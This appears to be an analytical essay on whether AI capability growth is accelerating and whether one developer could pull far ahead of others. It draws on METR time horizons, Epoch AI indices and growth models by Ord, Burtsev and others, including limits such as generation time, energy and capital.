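A slowdown in benchmark scores is hard to interpret because no score can exceed 100%. If successive models solve 50%, 90% and 99% of the problems, the logarithm of the score rises by 0.59 and then by only 0.10, which looks like a sharp slowdown. But the odds of success go from 1 to 9 to 99, which is slightly faster than exponential growth.

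Langley's model assumes that acceleration starts only above a threshold, so slow growth until now is not evidence against the model, and no past trend can confirm it. Burtsev adds that even a system that has begun to amplify its own improvements may show no acceleration for years. For example, if each improvement leads to one 5% larger, improvements take six months to feed back into research, and research gets harder at a continuous rate of 100% a year, the effect of an improvement takes about 21 years to double.

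### Task horizons and capability indices

Other measures do show a speed-up. One is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The horizon is measured in units of time and has no built-in maximum, though the tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

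METR (2026) put the doubling time of the longest horizon at 196.5 days over the whole series and 130.8 days since 2023. Annual growth has therefore risen from 3.6-fold to about sevenfold. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the fitted doubling time at about 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. METR's previous set of tasks gave 165.3 days for the period since 2023, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by about a fifth.

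Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the same data could show a plateau. They fit an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and find that its steepest point was on 6 June 2025. Their curve fits the horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but they say that the two figures aren't directly comparable. They chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every doubling equal weight.

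New data soon exceeded their curve. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling was probably below five hours. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR published an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that now stands at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, which was already above the older trend, and Opus 4.6 reached half the forecast horizon in February.

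Ge and colleagues didn't offer the curve as a forecast. Their second model, which is harder to dismiss, treats capability as the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve. The product can look exponential if new technologies keep arriving, but if they stop, the growth rate drops by one step each time a technology matures. In their fit, models' basic abilities grew fastest in November 2024, and the gains from training models to reason at length would grow fastest in June 2026.

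METR's series can't test that date well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and the leading models reached that level in spring 2026. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes illegitimate.

The research group Epoch AI tracks a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It finds that the best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterwards. Since then, the best score has risen at a steady rate.

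Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well each, fitted to earlier data, predicted later data. For the index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics measure, the best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The lines for the time horizons were fitted to their logarithms, so they represent exponential growth followed by faster exponential growth. A fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

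A single change in growth rate doesn't produce a ratio singleton. If the lag between two agents stays fixed and the growth rate doubles once, the ratio between them is squared and then stays constant. But several steadily accelerating curves also performed well on individual measures, and the eight candidates included both kinds of divergence. For METR's horizons, the data can't yet distinguish a candidate corresponding to Ord's law S' = S log S, which stays finite at every finite time, from one corresponding to S' = S(log S)^2, which reaches infinity in finite time.

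The most recent evidence is METR's November 2026 assessment of research inside Anthropic, which, according to Globaia, estimates that progress there has about doubled. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that earlier evidence of this kind, a staff survey about the use of AI in research, provided little information, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

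Doubling the growth rate at one laboratory would matter more than doubling it everywhere. If one developer's horizon doubled every 64.5 days and its rivals' every 129, the ratio of its horizon to theirs would double every 129 days. If that difference in growth rates lasted forever, the developer would become a ratio singleton under plain exponential growth.

### Returns to research

The jump in 2024 came from a new way of training models, so it needn't mean that AI was improving itself. A more direct approach is to estimate p from how quickly research gets harder. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord sets out the equation behind the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues:

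A' = δ L^λ A^(1-β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ sets the pace. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes the growth law with

p = 1 + λ - β

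Growth in efficiency therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Past data can give the ratio λ/β. When efficiency and research effort both grow exponentially, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Genewein and colleagues report that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, or about six times by a newer estimate. The growth rate of effort depends on what counts as research effort.

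| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in research effort per year | λ/β | p if λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 1.58 | 1.22 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 6 times | 4 times | 1.29 | 1.14 |

The figures for growth in effort are illustrative. A doubling might describe effort measured only by the number of researchers, while fourfold growth matches the rise in training compute. Someone who thinks progress depends mainly on experiments would choose the fourfold figure and could conclude that research on its own would slow down.

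*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* proposes measuring p from benchmark records, as the slope of log improvement speed against log capability. It also recommends repeating the estimate on a second, non-overlapping set of benchmarks. This is a sensible check, but given Ord's warning about finite data, an estimate above 1 would show acceleration only over the range the data cover.

### How far behind the followers are

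Acceleration produces a large ratio only if followers are some distance behind. Epoch AI's dated scores, which run to 1 September 2026, give a rough measure of this lag. For each developer's best model, they show when any developer first released a model that scored at least as high.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leaders, were so close that it is unclear which was ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 followed 47 days later with 162.5, and OpenAI's next flagship scored 161.1 in July. These differences are well within the margin of error.

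The table shows how far the other developers were behind the frontier. The last column converts each lag into a ratio of time horizons, assuming horizons double every 129 days.

| Developer | Best model | Days behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 133 | 2.0 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 150 | 2.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 161 | 2.4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 181 | 2.6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 188 | 2.7 |
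| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro (August) | 189 | 2.8 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 210 | 3.1 |

The Chinese developers Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai usually publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run them. On this measure, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind.

The lags show no common trend. Moonshot's fell from 207 days in July 2025 to 204, 173, 153 and then 133 with later releases. DeepSeek was 34 days behind when it released R1 in January 2025, but 260 days behind in April 2026. At 14 points a year, even a two-point error in a score changes the lag by about 52 days. Lags based on release dates also leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Globaia notes that METR's figure for Anthropic's progress is higher than the company's own mainly because METR's includes newer unreleased models.

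At today's pace, none of these lags produces a ratio that looks like domination. If progress became ten times faster and the lags stayed the same, a 47-day lag would mean a 12-fold ratio, a 133-day lag about 1,270-fold, and a 210-day lag about 80,000-fold.

### The time for one round of improvement

The equations in earlier sections assume that every gain in capability speeds up research immediately. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a better system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether a blow-up is possible.

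If each round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite at every date, however large the gains are. For example, suppose each round adds the square of current capability, which is the step-by-step version of S' = S^2, and the leader again starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.

| Rounds completed | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
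|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 66 | 42 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 19.7 million | 3.3 million | 6.0 |
| 6 | 390 trillion | 11 trillion | 36 |
| 7 | 1.5 × 10^29 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1,300 |

In the continuous version, the leader's capability became infinite at time 0.909. With discrete rounds, it stays finite after any number of rounds, but the leader is still a ratio singleton because by the end each round roughly squares the ratio. With six-month rounds, the ratio would reach 1.75 million after four years.

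A blow-up therefore requires rounds that shrink towards zero fast enough for their total time to be finite. If successive rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. The first hundred take 5.2 years, the first million take 14.4, and the total has no upper limit.

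If infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, capability can blow up, meaning it becomes infinite within that time, even if each round adds very little. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 times as long as the first and adds only 1/n to capability. If the first round takes a year, capability blows up after about 101 years. In another example, capability grows enormously with every round but never blows up, because the nth round takes 1/n times as long as the first. Whether capability blows up in the model therefore doesn't show which agent would be more dangerous this century.

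Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades to develop, and a better way of training models takes months. A change to the software around a model can take seconds, but an AI that keeps rewriting the software around itself will probably run out of useful changes unless somebody also improves the model.

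Burtsev finds a related speed limit. Let R be the self-amplification number, meaning how much further improvement each improvement brings about. Let τ be the delay before an improvement feeds back into research, and h the rate at which progress makes research harder. The effect of a small improvement then grows at a rate G that satisfies

1 + G/h = R e^(-Gτ)

If G is positive, the left side is greater than 1, so e^(Gτ) must be less than R. This gives

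G < ln(R) / τ

Adding researchers and chips brings G closer to this limit but not past it. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months. To go faster, the developer has to shorten the delay or get a larger improvement from each round.

Agents can still diverge quickly under this limit. Burtsev's capability scale is logarithmic, so if the gap between two agents doubles every six months, the ratio of their efficiencies is squared every six months, much as in the table above. A fixed delay prevents the gap from becoming infinite in finite time, but still allows it to grow without bound.

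In Burtsev's model, the process ends because research gets harder near the frontier. In the version with a capability ceiling of 1, R is proportional to the remaining distance to the ceiling. If R starts at 2 and nothing else changes, it falls to 1 when capability is halfway to the ceiling, and from then on the effects of improvements fade. A new scientific approach could raise the ceiling and restart the process.

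### Power and money

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* derives maximum rates of improvement from a site's electrical power, cooling, memory and bandwidth, and identifies conditions under which those maximums rule out a blow-up.

Physics sets the most basic limit on capability growth. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, so a one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits per second. If each unit of capability requires at least some fixed number of erasures, capability can grow at most linearly on a fixed power supply.

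The second condition matters because a cap on power limits how many operations a computer performs but not how much each one achieves. If better algorithms could keep reducing the computation needed for the next gain, with no minimum, capability could still blow up on fixed power, as it does on the fixed pool in Langley's model. There is surely some minimum, but nobody knows how far today's methods are above it.

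An AI developer can also buy more power. The framework describes capital, K, by

K' = rK^ζ - δK - deployment costs

where r is the rate of reinvestment and δ now stands for depreciation. Capital can blow up only if ζ is greater than 1, so that each dollar earns more as the total grows, and only from a high enough starting point. With ζ = 1.5, r = 0.1, δ = 0.2 and no deployment costs, that point is 4. A developer that starts at 5 expands faster and faster, while one that starts at 3 slowly shrinks to nothing. This is another way to get a ratio singleton, and it requires neither self-improving AI nor any contest between the two developers.

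Limits on energy would eventually stop this growth too. Ord notes that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that growth beyond it would be slow, and at most cubic in time because the reachable volume grows at that rate. If one expanding agent trailed another by a fixed time, the ratio between them would then fall back towards 1.

### Which divergence survives

The table assumes that the agents share a growth law, that they don't interfere with each other, and that followers don't shrink away.

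| Limit | Can the ratio become infinite on a date? | Can it grow without bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per round, with percentage gains that keep rising | No | Yes |
| Minimum time per round, with constant percentage gains | No | No, it levels off |
| Fixed power and a minimum amount of computation per gain | No | No, it falls towards 1 |
| Ceiling on capability | No | No, it returns to 1 |

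Each of these limits rules out blow-up. The first still allows divergence in the limit, but only while percentage gains keep rising, and Ord finds it quite plausible that they would settle at a constant level. In the path he sketches, growth starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. It speeds up as AI takes over the research and rounds get shorter, continues as a much faster exponential once rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

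The lags above roughly indicate how large a lead this path could produce. As an example, assume the doubling time drops from 129 days to 14, capability can then rise ten-billion-fold before it levels off, and a follower takes the same path 133 days later. The leader's advantage climbs from twofold to about 720-fold in the first 133 days after its growth speeds up, and stays at that level for about 11 months. The leader then reaches the ceiling, and the follower catches up 133 days later. If capability could rise only a hundredfold, the advantage would peak at about 120-fold after three months and then shrink.
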